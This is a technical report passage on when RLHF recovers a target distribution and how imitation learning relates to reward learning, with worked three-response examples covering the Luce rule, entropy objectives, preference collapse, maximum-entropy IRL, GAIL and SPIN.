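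However, retraining a model on its own winners does not necessarily lead to the Nash policy π*, and can move the model away from it even when the model starts nearby. If π* gives every response some probability, as in the cyclic example, its win rate against any policy is exactly one half. The average of 2w_π(y) under π* is therefore 1, so by Jensen's inequality the average of log 2w_π(y) is at most 0. Each round of retraining changes KL(π*‖π) by minus that average, so the divergence never falls, and it rises unless retraining leaves the model unchanged.

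## What must annotators be like for RLHF to recover a target distribution?

RLHF recovers a target distribution if annotators favour the responses that the target makes more likely than the reference policy does, and if β matches how sharply they choose. If they favour responses that are likely under the target, regardless of the reference, RLHF usually produces a different distribution. Whether RLHF can recover a target matters for the imitation claim because the target would be an expert that exists before training, unlike the tilted policy. As before, uncited calculations and arguments are original.

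### Comparisons as evidence of a hidden distribution

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, suppose that an annotator has an implicit preference distribution p* over responses and prefers a to b with probability

p*(a) / [p*(a) + p*(b)]

This is the Luce choice rule from mathematical psychology. It has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with p* in place of exp(r), so fitting the reward gives r = log p* plus a constant, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing. The rewards in the three-response example correspond to an annotator with p* = 0.692, 0.231 and 0.077, whatever the reference policy is. The chosen responses follow a different distribution from p*, so this annotator is a new candidate for the expert.

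Dumoulin and colleagues tested the result with a simulated annotator who compared numbers between −10 and 10 and whose p* had two peaks. They trained a small neural network on 32,768 comparisons to learn a reward, and the normalised exponential of that reward closely matched p*.

Psychologists have used the Luce rule to draw samples from people. In Sanborn and Griffiths (2007), which Dumoulin and colleagues cite, a person chooses between a sampling algorithm's current item and a proposed one, and the algorithm continues from the chosen item. If the person follows the rule, the items eventually appear with the frequencies given by p*. An imitator could train on these samples even though the person didn't produce them. But the procedure assumes that people follow the rule, so it doesn't show that they do.

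If p* is the ideal model, developers don't need a separate reward. They can use log π_θ as the reward in the pairwise loss, which is then minimized when π_θ = p*. DPO keeps the reference model in its loss, so with Luce annotators it converges to a policy proportional to π_ref·p*^(1/β). Dumoulin and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with β set to 1, 4 and 16.

### Two annotators treated as one

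Annotators' combined choices can violate the Luce rule even if each annotator follows it. Dumoulin and colleagues imagine two people rating coffee at different temperatures, where one likes it iced and the other likes it hot. The dataset doesn't record who made each choice. A reward model trained as if all the choices came from one person gives the highest reward to lukewarm coffee, which neither of them enjoys.

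A version with three drinks shows how this happens. Suppose the first person's p* for iced, lukewarm and hot coffee is in the ratio 81 : 27 : 1, and the second person's is the reverse. Each prefers their favourite to lukewarm coffee 75% of the time, but prefers lukewarm coffee to their least favourite 96% of the time, so lukewarm coffee wins 61% of its comparisons overall.

| Distribution | Iced | Lukewarm | Hot |
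|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.743 | 0.248 | 0.009 |
| Second person | 0.009 | 0.248 | 0.743 |
| Average of the two | 0.376 | 0.248 | 0.376 |
| RLHF on the pooled choices, β = 1, uniform reference | 0.282 | 0.436 | 0.282 |

At β = 0.1, a model trained with RLHF would serve lukewarm coffee 97% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model fits the pooled choices perfectly here, so the developers could not detect the problem by checking the fit. A single annotator whose p* was the average in the table would choose lukewarm over iced coffee only 40% of the time, and RLHF would recover that average.

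The same thing happened with language models. Dumoulin and colleagues trained one model on short sentences and another on long ones, and used them as simulated annotators. When one of the two, picked at random, made each comparison, the model trained on those comparisons wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator. When a single annotator with the average of the two distributions made all the comparisons, the model learned to write both short and long sentences. Inferring which annotator made each choice solved the coffee problem but failed in the larger experiment. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest recording annotators' identities where possible.

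### What standard RLHF recovers

*Beyond RLHF* makes the target explicit. It assumes an ideal language model π* and annotators who prefer a to b with odds

(π*(a)/π*(b))^γ

At γ = 1 this is the Luce rule. As γ falls towards 0, choices approach coin tosses. The reward that fits these choices is γ·log π*, plus a constant. Substituting it into the formula for the tilted policy gives the RLHF optimum:

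π_ref · exp(γ·log π*/β) / Z ∝ π_ref · π*^(γ/β)

The distribution RLHF produces still depends on the reference model. Suppose γ = 1 and annotators make the usual choices, but the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The target is still 0.692, 0.231 and 0.077. RLHF at β = 1 multiplies the reference probabilities by 9, 3 and 1, giving 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, which normalise to 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. The trained model therefore writes A and B equally often, although annotators prefer A to B three to one.

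The optimum equals π* only if the reference is proportional to π*^(1−γ/β). A uniform reference meets this condition when β = γ, but no useful language model is uniform over all texts. At β = 2γ, the reference must be proportional to the square root of π*, which is flatter than the target, and training sharpens it into π*. If the reference already equals the target, training moves the policy away from it. At β = γ, the resulting policy is proportional to the square of π*, which raises A's probability from 0.692 to 0.890.

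A different β can sometimes compensate. With the reference 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, RLHF at β = 0.5 produces 0.711, 0.237 and 0.053, close to the target. This works because the reference probabilities are nearly proportional to the reciprocals of the target probabilities. A prompt with a differently shaped reference would need a different β.

The comparisons also can't determine γ, because they reveal only π*^γ. The choices in the example fit a target of 0.692, 0.231 and 0.077 with γ = 1, and they fit a target of 0.890, 0.099 and 0.011 equally well with γ = 0.5. *Beyond RLHF* treats γ as a setting that developers choose, typically between 0 and 1. The developers therefore decide how concentrated the target is, and the annotators' choices determine everything else about it.

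### Two ways to recover the target

One remedy changes the training objective. Write H(π) for the entropy of the policy, the average of −log π(y|x) over its own responses, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability more widely. The KL penalty splits into two parts:

−β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·H(π) + β·E[log π_ref(y|x)]

The first part is a bonus for variety, and the second rewards responses that the reference finds likely. Dropping the second part and giving the entropy a weight of γ leaves

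E[r] + γ·H(π) = γ·E[log π* − log π] + constant = −γ·KL(π‖π*) + constant

Maximising this objective minimises reverse KL to π*, so the optimum is π* for any reference that doesn't affect the reward fit.

The other remedy leaves RLHF alone and changes the assumption about annotators. Suppose that they judge how much more likely a response is under the target than under the reference, with odds

[(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) / (π*(b)/π_ref(b))]^γ

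The fitted reward is then γ·log(π*/π_ref) plus a constant, and the RLHF optimum is

π_ref · (π*/π_ref)^(γ/β) = π_ref^(1−γ/β) · π*^(γ/β)

up to normalisation. If β = γ, the reference cancels and the optimum is exactly π*. Dumoulin and colleagues give this result for DPO and suggest that it could apply if annotators correct for the basic fluency of the text. A reference that already equals the target now does no harm, since annotators are indifferent between all responses and training changes nothing.

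Such annotators would choose differently from those in the example. With reference probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for A, B and C and the same target, they would prefer A to B 90% of the time instead of 75%, and A to C 98% of the time instead of 90%. They would also have to change their choices whenever developers changed the reference policy, even when comparing the same two responses.

The same circularity also arises here, because we can always satisfy this rule with γ = β by defining π* as the tilted policy. The assumption is substantive only if we can identify π* from something other than the comparisons, such as a record of how people actually answer.

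### More data and the choice of β

*Beyond RLHF* criticises earlier theory on similar grounds. Many theorems show that RLHF approaches the optimum of its own objective as data accumulate, but they don't explain why that optimum is desirable. The paper instead proves convergence to π* for three methods. The first fits the language model directly to the choices, using DPO's loss without the reference. The second trains the language model to reproduce a reward model's choice probabilities. The third optimises the entropy objective above, which the paper calls reverse KL.

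For each method, the forward KL from π* to the trained model is, with high probability, at most a constant divided by the number of comparisons. The proofs assume that annotators follow the rule with a known γ, that the model can represent π*, and that the compared responses cover the relevant differences between policies, and they omit any KL penalty. The constant grows exponentially with the range of log-probabilities, which is wide for long texts, so the bound is of little use for estimating how many comparisons a real model needs. The bound for the entropy objective has a smaller coverage term, which the paper gives as a reason why training on the model's own responses often works better.

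Standard RLHF has no such guarantee under the same rule. With a fixed β, more data only bring the policy closer to π_ref·π*^(γ/β). If developers lower β towards zero as data accumulate, the policy ends up always giving the response that π* makes most likely. In the example, the target probability of A is 0.692, but the policy's probability of A stays at 0.375 with β fixed and goes to 1 as β approaches zero. Those who see the penalty as part of the goal can reply that β was never meant to vanish, but they are then aiming for a policy other than π*.

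The paper illustrates this with a toy experiment in which the target and reference are random distributions over a vocabulary of ten items, with ten contexts. As the amount of data grows, RLHF's error levels off above zero, even with the best β for each amount, while the entropy objective's error keeps falling. The simulated annotators follow the assumed rule, so the experiment tests the mathematics but not whether real annotators follow that rule.

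For real text, the paper trained Pythia models to summarise posts and had GPT-4 compare their summaries with human-written ones:

| Model | RLHF win rate | Corrected objective win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 72.0% | 73.0% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 82.0% | 84.0% |

These differences are small. The test used about 600 summaries, so sampling error alone is about 1.5 to 1.8 points for a single win rate. Win rates also don't show whether a model has recovered a distribution, since a model that always wrote the best summary would score even higher.

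The corrected objective in these runs kept the KL penalty and added an entropy term. Its optimum is proportional to π_ref^α·π*^(1−α), with α = β/(β+γ), so it still depends on the reference. With β = γ = 1 and the reference 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the optimum is 0.355, 0.355 and 0.290. Standard RLHF with the same total weight, β = 2, gives 0.211, 0.366 and 0.423. The added entropy reduces the reference's influence, but only the version without a KL penalty recovers the target.

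### Why only entropy matches the choice probabilities

Jiancong Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) reach the entropy objective in a different way in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. (This is a different Xiao from the one who wrote the 2025 imitation paper.) They call a policy "preference matching" if it gives each response the probability exp(r)/Σexp(r), where the sum runs over all responses. This policy is π* for γ = 1. If people prefer A to B three to one, a matching model writes A three times as often as B.

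They then ask which regularisers lead to such a policy. Let the policy maximise the average of r + R(π), where R is an unknown function of the response's probability. At the optimum, a small transfer of probability from one response to another can't raise the total, so for every response

r + R(π) + π·R′(π) = constant

A matching policy also satisfies r = log π + constant. Substituting this gives

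R(π) + π·R′(π) = −log π + constant

The left side is the derivative of π·R(π). Integrating and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

C₁ adds the same amount to the objective for every policy. So does C₂/π, because multiplying it by π and summing over the responses gives C₂ times the number of responses. Only −log π affects the optimum, and its average is the policy's entropy, which enters the objective with a weight of exactly 1.

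Jiancong Xiao and colleagues extend the proof to regularisers that also depend on the response. At β = 1, the KL penalty contributes −log π + log π_ref, so the policy matches preferences only if log π_ref is the same for every response, meaning that the reference is uniform. Replacing KL with another f-divergence doesn't remove the reference's influence.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) stresses that β in standard RLHF sets both the weight of the reference policy and the sharpness of the learned policy. Raising β to stop the learned policy from exaggerating a majority preference therefore also increases the influence of a non-uniform reference policy.

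### Preference collapse

The reference model can also outweigh the annotators' preferences, as in the earlier case where it produced C 90% of the time and the trained model still favoured C. If the reference model never produces a response, no finite reward can make the trained model produce it. Jiancong Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse, because the trained model then leaves out a minority view, or even a majority one, that the reference model lacked.

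They looked for the conditions of collapse in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two models that were small even for 2024. For random pairs of responses, the reference model often gave nearly all of the pair's probability to one response, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect this is because the responses differ in length, since the probability of a text shrinks with every token. This weakens the link to minority opinions, because a model can express the same opinion in thousands of wordings, and the probability of one exact wording is a poor measure of how often the model expresses that opinion.

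The pure entropy objective didn't work well on real text. Most possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and an entropy bonus rewards a model for spreading probability over them. On OPT-1.3B, perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. Jiancong Xiao and colleagues therefore used a conditional version, which applies the entropy bonus where the reference probability exceeds a threshold and the KL penalty elsewhere. If the threshold is 0.2 and the reference probabilities of A, B and C are again 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, this version gives them probabilities of 0.184, 0.612 and 0.204. B and C are in the right proportion, but A, the best response, has a reference probability below the threshold and becomes even rarer than under standard RLHF.

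To measure matching, they computed the KL divergence between the language model's relative probabilities and the reward model's on pairs of responses. The conditional version lowered it from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B (β = 1) and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B (β = 0.1), though neither result is close to zero.

The Llama responses also grew from 108 to 254 tokens on average, while the reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. Values this small are probably averages per token, in which case the total entropy of a response rose only because responses became longer. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus in online training, warns that a model can increase its total entropy this way.

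### Do people choose what is likely or what is good?

The target model assumes that an annotator prefers a response because an ideal writer would produce it more often. This assumption is natural when the comparisons are about belief. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) develops methods for learning flexible distributions from comparisons and uses them to represent what people believe. But an annotator comparing two chatbot answers is usually judging which is better.

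The two judgements can differ widely. Suppose an ideal assistant replies "I don't know" 10% of the time and otherwise gives a helpful explanation, in one of 900 equally likely wordings. Each wording has a probability of 0.1%, so an annotator who followed the Luce rule would prefer "I don't know" to any particular explanation by 100 to 1, which hardly anyone would do.

Length produces the same effect. Dumoulin and colleagues found that their simulated annotator trained on long sentences preferred short sentences to long ones 97% of the time under the Luce rule. Normalising the log-probabilities by length reduced this to 5%. They cite evidence that longer responses are preferred slightly more often in real preference data, which counts against the Luce rule without normalisation. Lowering γ would weaken the bias towards short texts but could not reverse it.

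Annotators largely avoid this problem if they judge how much more likely each response is under the target than under the reference. Suppose the reference outputs "I don't know" half the time and spreads the other half over the same 900 explanations. The target makes each explanation 1.8 times as likely and "I don't know" 0.2 times as likely, so annotators would prefer an explanation by 9 to 1, which is much more plausible. But they see only two responses and don't know how often the reference produces either. Their choices might resemble this rule for wording and length, where the reference and target have the same tendencies, but depart from it where the reference is unusual.

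Jiancong Xiao and colleagues cite annotator disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from earlier projects, but such rates don't show whether each person's choices vary or different people have different fixed preferences. Suppose that 75% of choices favour A over B. If every annotator has a 75% chance of choosing A each time, a person who sees the pair twice will make the same choice 62.5% of the time. If three quarters of annotators always choose A and the rest always choose B, everyone will repeat their choice. RLHF learns the same reward from both groups, so it trains the same model.

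Developers might still want different models in the two cases. When people have settled tastes, a model that writes B a quarter of the time represents the minority. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* argues that some random variation is also worth preserving, such as the choice between two synonyms. But on a factual question, a model that matched its annotators would repeat their mistakes as often as they made them. Jiancong Xiao and colleagues therefore require matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer.

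## Can imitation learning instead be written as a case of reward learning?

Imitation learning can be written as reward learning, and this takes fewer approximations than reducing RLHF to imitation. For single responses, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) finds a reward whose optimal policy is the one that behaviour cloning learns. However, that reward may contain only the expert's own probabilities. As before, uncited calculations and arguments are original to this report.

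### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so a zero reward is consistent with any expert. Ziebart and colleagues addressed this problem in 2008 with maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that the expert acts partly at random but favours higher rewards. *Energy-Based Imitation Learning* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2021) gives the model's probability for a whole sequence of states and actions as exp(reward)/Z. If an expert writes A three times as often as B, the reward for A must therefore be ln 3 higher. A zero reward would predict purely random behaviour, so it no longer fits this expert.

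With language models, the reference policy can replace pure randomness as the starting point. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, state the problem as

maximise over r: E[log π_r(y|x)], averaged over the expert's responses

where π_r = the policy π that maximises E[r(x, y)] − KL(π‖π_ref)

This problem is bilevel in the usual sense, unlike Proposition 4.1, because the outer choice of reward changes the inner problem. For whole responses the inner solution is the tilted policy at β = 1, and substituting it leaves

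maximise over r: E[log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y) − log Z(x)]

Apart from the sign, this is the cloning loss in Xiao and colleagues' derivation, with demonstrations in place of chosen responses. The solution is therefore the same:

r(x, y) = log[π_E(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + a constant for each prompt

With this reward, π_r equals the expert's distribution π_E. The result requires an unrestricted reward and a reference policy that gives some probability to everything the expert writes.

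Suppose an expert writes A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and the reference policy is uniform over the three. The rewards are then ln 1.8, ln 0.9 and ln 0.3, or about 0.59, −0.11 and −1.20. The tilted policy reproduces the expert's percentages.

The identity behind RLHF's second stage shows why the two methods agree. At β = 1, a policy's reward minus its KL penalty falls short of log Z, the best possible score, by the policy's divergence from the tilted policy. Putting the expert in the place of the policy gives

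log Z − {E[r] − KL(π_E‖π_ref)} = KL(π_E‖π_r)

where the average is over the expert's responses. The left side measures how far the expert is from optimal under r, and the right side is the forward KL that cloning minimises. In the example, a zero reward leaves the expert 0.20 short, because the expert departs from the reference and gains nothing by it. Under the fitted reward the shortfall is zero.

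*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes the same relation for sequences of actions. It shows that several IRL methods with quite different losses all maximise the likelihood of the expert's behaviour, explicitly or implicitly.

### Limited rewards, finite data and random environments

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of the equivalence. With an entropy bonus, each reward in a given family has its own optimal policy. IRL over the family of rewards then has the same solution as maximum likelihood over these optimal policies.

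For cloning and IRL to be equivalent, the cloned model must be able to represent the same set of policies that the reward model can produce. Suppose that a reward model cannot distinguish B from C. With the demonstrations above and a uniform reference, IRL gives A 60% and B and C 20% each, while cloning with an unrestricted model gives A 60%, B 30% and C 10%. The two agree again if the cloned model must also treat B and C alike. Cloning and IRL can therefore differ in practice because of what the reward model can represent, even though the principle is the same.

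With finite data, the equivalence holds exactly if the environment is deterministic, meaning that each action in a state always leads to the same next state. Generating one response meets this condition because adding a token to a text has only one possible result. A conversation does not meet it if the user's replies count as part of the environment. The two losses then differ by a term that averages to zero over the expert's true distribution but usually not over a finite sample. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the min-max form of IRL remains convex, so any local optimum is also global, whereas fitting the reward by maximum likelihood can be non-convex.

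They also show that, for rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features, the excess KL divergence falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier guarantees for IRL fell only as 1/√n, so halving the error took four times as much data. The new result holds even if no reward in the family fits the expert perfectly. For the three-response example, standard statistical theory gives a typical divergence of about 1/n, so 100 demonstrations leave a forward KL of around 0.01.

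Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, obtain similar rates for adversarial imitation, in which the learner also acts in the environment. If both the reward and the policy are regularised, their error bound shrinks as 1/N + 1/K, with N demonstrations and K rounds of interaction. They stress that published rates for cloning and IRL often refer to different measures of error, so a better exponent doesn't necessarily mean a better method. In a deterministic environment with matching families, cloning and IRL choose the same policy from the same data, so neither can need fewer demonstrations than the other.

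### Adversarial imitation as a game

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, replaces the likelihood with a game. A classifier D(y) estimates the probability that the expert, rather than the policy, produced y. The game is

minimise over π, maximise over D: E_E[log D(y)] + E_π[log(1 − D(y))]

where the first average is over the expert's responses and the second over the policy's. For a fixed policy, the best classifier is π_E/(π_E + π). Substituting it turns the objective into twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between expert and policy, minus log 4. This divergence is a symmetric relative of KL, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. At equilibrium the policy therefore matches the expert, and the classifier answers ½ for everything.

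The policy's reward is −log(1 − D). In the example, when the policy is uniform, A, B and C receive rewards of 1.03, 0.64 and 0.26. If the policy then switched to always writing A, the best classifier would assign a probability of only 37.5% that A came from the expert, but 100% for B and C. B and C would then receive higher rewards than A, which would push the policy away from A. Small alternating updates reduce these swings, but Chen, Zou and colleagues still consider instability the main weakness of adversarial IRL.

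At equilibrium the reward is the same for every response. It helped train the policy but no longer ranks responses, so developers could not use it to train another model from scratch. Maximum-entropy IRL, in contrast, produces a reward that they can use to reconstruct the expert.

GAIL normally also includes an entropy bonus, which keeps the equilibrium policy from exactly matching the expert's. With an entropy weight of 0.1, the policy in the example settles at about 0.56, 0.31 and 0.13 instead of the expert's 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

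Liu, He and colleagues ask whether the alternation is necessary. It arises because the likelihood contains Z, which IRL methods often estimate with samples from the current policy. Their energy-based method avoids Z by score matching: it adds noise to the demonstrations and trains an energy function whose slope points back to the originals. Low energy then marks behaviour that is common in the demonstrations. They freeze this function, use its negative as a reward and run reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. Since the energy is −log π_E plus a constant,

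E[energy] − H(π) = KL(π‖π_E) + constant

so the policy minimises reverse KL to the expert. Without the entropy bonus it would always choose the expert's most common action.

This procedure has the same two stages as RLHF, except that the reward comes from demonstrations. Reinforcement learning on a frozen reward can therefore be imitation in the ordinary sense. However, this kind of score matching needs continuous actions, so it does not directly apply to text, which consists of discrete tokens.

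### Learning rewards from example answers

For language models, Wulfmeier and colleagues derive a loss that contains cloning as a setting. They modify an existing method called inverse soft Q-learning, which represents the reward through a policy and a value function v, an estimate of the future reward from a given point in the text. For each token that the expert wrote, the loss is

−log π(token|s) + c·[v(s) + log π(token|s) − γ·v(s′)]²

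where s is the text before the token, s′ is the text after it and γ discounts future value. The expression in square brackets is the reward that the policy and value function imply, so the added term penalises large rewards. Setting c to zero leaves ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Training uses only the expert's texts, without new samples from the model.

When c is positive, the optimum generally changes. If a whole response is treated as one action, there is no future value after it, and the best v for a prompt is minus the average of log π over the expert's answers. The penalty then equals c times the variance of log π over those answers. This variance is zero when the policy gives each answer the same probability, so the penalty pushes the policy away from the expert's exact frequencies and towards an even spread. This may explain part of the greater diversity that Wulfmeier and colleagues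 report.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* trains the reward and the policy as separate models, alternating between improving the policy under the current reward and adjusting the reward to fit the demonstrations. Like the cloning loss, each reward update favours the expert's answers over the policy's own. In effect, it treats the expert's answer as a preferred response, even though no one has compared that answer with any other.

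Zeng, Liu and colleagues report that the learned reward also helps to predict held-out preference judgements. At the ideal optimum, it predicts that a beats b with odds

[π_E(a)/π_ref(a)] / [π_E(b)/π_ref(b)]

Annotators would have to follow this same rule for RLHF at β = 1 to recover π_E. Demonstrations alone can therefore supply the kind of reward RLHF needs, but its predictions match real annotators only if they follow this relative rule.

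### Self-play fine-tuning

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) turns demonstrations into pairs that look like preference data. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start with a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning. The current model π_t answers the prompts in the demonstration dataset, and each demonstrated answer y counts as preferred to the model's answer y′. The next model minimises

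E[log(1 + exp(−d))], with d = λ·log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − λ·log[π(y′)/π_t(y′)]

and the process repeats. This is the DPO loss with the current model as reference and λ in place of β. In their main experiment the demonstrations were dialogues generated by OpenAI models, so the expert was itself a language model.

Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that the process can stop at the expert's distribution. If π_t = π_E, then y and y′ come from the same distribution, so d averages zero for any new policy. Because the loss is convex, its average is then at least its value at d = 0, which the unchanged model already achieves. If π_t differs from π_E, then for some λ the unchanged model is not optimal.

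A further theorem gives the exact result of one ideal step:

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t·(π_E/π_t)^(1/λ)

This follows from the density-ratio result for independent rejected responses, which makes λ·log(π_{t+1}/π_t) equal to log(π_E/π_t) plus a constant. At λ = 1 the model reaches the expert's distribution in one step. A larger λ takes it only part of the way, and a smaller one carries it past. From a uniform start, with the expert at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the steps are:

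| λ | A, B, C after one step | A, B, C after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.473, 0.334, 0.193 | 0.539, 0.320, 0.141 |
| 1 | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 |
| 0.75 | 0.672, 0.267, 0.062 | 0.574, 0.310, 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 0.783, 0.196, 0.022 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.999, 0.001, below 10⁻⁷ | C above 0.999 |

Each ideal step multiplies log(π_t/π_E) by 1 − 1/λ, apart from a constant, so repeated ideal steps converge only if λ is greater than ½. At λ = ½ the model alternates between two distributions, and below ½ each overshoot is larger than the last. Chen, Deng and colleagues conclude from their theorem that the process naturally converges to the data distribution, and they recommend a larger λ near the end for stability. Their conclusion holds for ideal steps when λ is above ½. Real training can still be stable at lower values, because a limited number of gradient updates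 doesn't complete an ideal step.

Their implementation also departs from the theorem after the first round, when it combines new model answers with those from the previous round. The rejected answers then come from a mixture of two models, so training no longer reaches the expert's distribution in one step, even with λ = 1. That distribution is still a fixed point once both models match it.

SPIN and DPO applied to human comparisons can use the same loss for different tasks, so the form of the loss is not enough to classify a method.

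### Demonstrations and comparisons as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, place both kinds of data in one model. A person chooses an option c from a set of options with probability

exp(b·r(c)) / Σ exp(b·r(c′))

where the sum runs over the whole set and b measures how reliably the person picks better options. In a comparison the set contains the two responses on show, which gives the Bradley–Terry model when b = 1. In a demonstration it contains everything the person could have done, which gives maximum-entropy IRL. Jeon and colleagues treat many other signals in the same way. When a person switches a robot off, for example, the alternative was to let it continue.

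In the original three-response example, where exp(reward) is in the ratio 9 : 3 : 1, the same person would choose A over B 75% of the time and would write A 69% of the time if asked for a demonstration. This person's comparisons and demonstrations determine the same reward differences. Both are then special cases of reward-rational choice, and neither is a special case of the other.

RLHF and IRL can still produce different policies when the comparisons and demonstrations follow the same choice model. With the earlier reference of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, RLHF at β = 1 turned these preferences into probabilities of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. IRL with the same reference and KL penalty, applied to the person's demonstrations, produces 0.692, 0.231 and 0.077. The policies differ because IRL fits the reward relative to the reference, while the reward inferred from comparisons does not depend on the reference.

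Jeon and colleagues warn that developers cannot see which options a person had when giving a demonstration, so they may assume the wrong ones. Suppose the person recognises A as the best answer but cannot write it, so their demonstrations are 75% B and 25% C. A learner that assumes A was available concludes that A has an infinitely low reward. Comparisons avoid this mistake because the person sees A and can choose it.

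*A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) unifies demonstrations and preferences differently, by treating both as rankings between behaviours. It sets up a game in which one player chooses a reward that respects the rankings and the other chooses a policy that maximises this reward. If the only ranking is that the expert is at least as good as the current policy, a suitable loss gives GAIL and related methods. If the rankings come from a fixed preference dataset, another loss gives reward learning from comparisons.

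Their own loss works with both. It trains the reward towards 0 on the worse behaviour and towards a chosen number k on the better one. For single responses and a comparison between expert and policy, the best reward is

r(y) = k·π_E(y) / [π_E(y) + π(y)]

which is k times GAIL's ideal classifier. The policy is at equilibrium only if it matches the expert. Sikchi and colleagues prove a bound for imperfect training, in which the performance gap grows with the square root of the policy's optimisation error and the fourth root of the reward's error. Reducing the bound tenfold when reward error dominates therefore requires an error 10,000 times smaller.

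They value preferences because demonstrations leave most behaviour unranked. Even unlimited expert data shows only that the expert is better than the alternatives, whereas preferences can also rank two poor attempts. A learner still far from the expert may need those rankings.

### Supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning

The equivalence also works from the policy's side. Take any language model p and define the reward for each token as β·log p(token|text so far). Now maximise the total reward plus β times the entropy. At the last token, the best attainable value is

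β·log Σ exp(log p) = β·log 1 = 0

because the probabilities of all possible tokens add up to one. The choice of the previous token therefore has no effect on later value, and the same calculation applies there and at every earlier token. The optimal policy is p itself. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use this construction to show that maximum likelihood over any family of policies with bounded log-probabilities is IRL over the matching rewards, on finite data as well and in any environment.

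Supervised fine-tuning is thus a form of reward learning, as Wang and colleagues and *Beyond Imitation* also concluded. The reward here is a rescaled log-probability. But the same construction works for any policy. Even a model that types random letters is optimal for a reward equal to the logarithm of its own probabilities. Calling that model's training reinforcement learning is as uninformative as saying that RLHF imitates its own optimum.

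The implicit reward can still be useful. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) clone a robot policy π and use α·log(π/p) as a reward, where p is a uniform policy and α sets the scale. In familiar states, this rewards the expert's actions and penalises others. They design π to revert to p in unfamiliar states, which brings the reward there close to zero. The robot therefore gains by returning to situations from the demonstrations, an incentive that cloning alone does not provide. With this reward, they maintained or improved a large robot model's performance on all six simulated tasks they tried.

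A policy that gives only a single response has no later steps in which to drift, so the outcome depends only on the penalty. Penalising departures from p with coefficient α reproduces the clone. Scherer and colleagues instead penalise departures from the clone. With the same coefficient, this would change the clone's probabilities from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Although the reward comes entirely from imitation, the new policy gives the expert's favourite answer more probability than the expert does.

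### What remains of "special case"

These reductions preserve the optimal policy under different conditions, and most of them change the loss:

| Method | Reproduces its expert exactly when |
|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy IRL | the reward can represent log(π_E/π_ref) and data are unlimited |
| GAIL | there is no entropy bonus and both players are unrestricted |
| SPIN | losers come only from the current model, and λ = 1 (one step) or λ > ½ (many) |

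When two methods can each be written as the other, calling one a special case means little unless we specify how to convert the data. Developers can easily convert demonstrations into comparisons by pairing them with samples from the reference policy, as in the first round of SPIN. Running both stages of RLHF on these pairs at β = 1 then yields π_E. The expert exists before training, and building the pairs does not require knowing the reward. It is therefore informative to call behaviour cloning a case of the RLHF procedure with respect to the optimum, although it uses no human preferences.

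The opposite conversion is harder. The winners of ordinary comparisons have the wrong distribution, and weighting reference samples by exp(r/β) requires the reward that RLHF was meant to learn. There is a way around this if annotators are available during sampling and follow the Bradley–Terry model. As in the psychologists' sampling method, the winner of each comparison stays and faces a new response, here drawn from the reference. The chance of moving from a to b is

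π_ref(b)·exp(r(b)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]

Multiplying this by π_ref(a)·exp(r(a)) gives an expression that is symmetric in a and b. Moves from a to b therefore balance moves from b to a when responses follow π_ref·exp(r)/Z, the tilted policy at β = 1.

In the original three-response example, after enough comparisons, A wins 69% of the time, compared with 48% when the pairs are independent. Cloning the successive winners would give the same optimum as RLHF at β = 1, without a reward model. The annotators and their preferences are the same in both cases, so whether RLHF imitates the preferred responses depends on how developers choose the pairs.

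## If the optimum is the same, why do the trained models differ?

Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses and RLHF would produce different models even with unlimited data, because their optima differ on ordinary labelled pairs. Xiao and colleagues, who hold that the optimum is the same, attribute the difference to limited data and computation and to the direction of the KL divergence. The direction can matter when a model cannot reach its target, but the difference in targets is enough to explain RLHF's narrower output. Two-stage RLHF also often beats methods that train a policy directly on the same comparisons, which is harder to explain because the two can have the same optimum. As before, calculations and arguments without a citation are this report's own.

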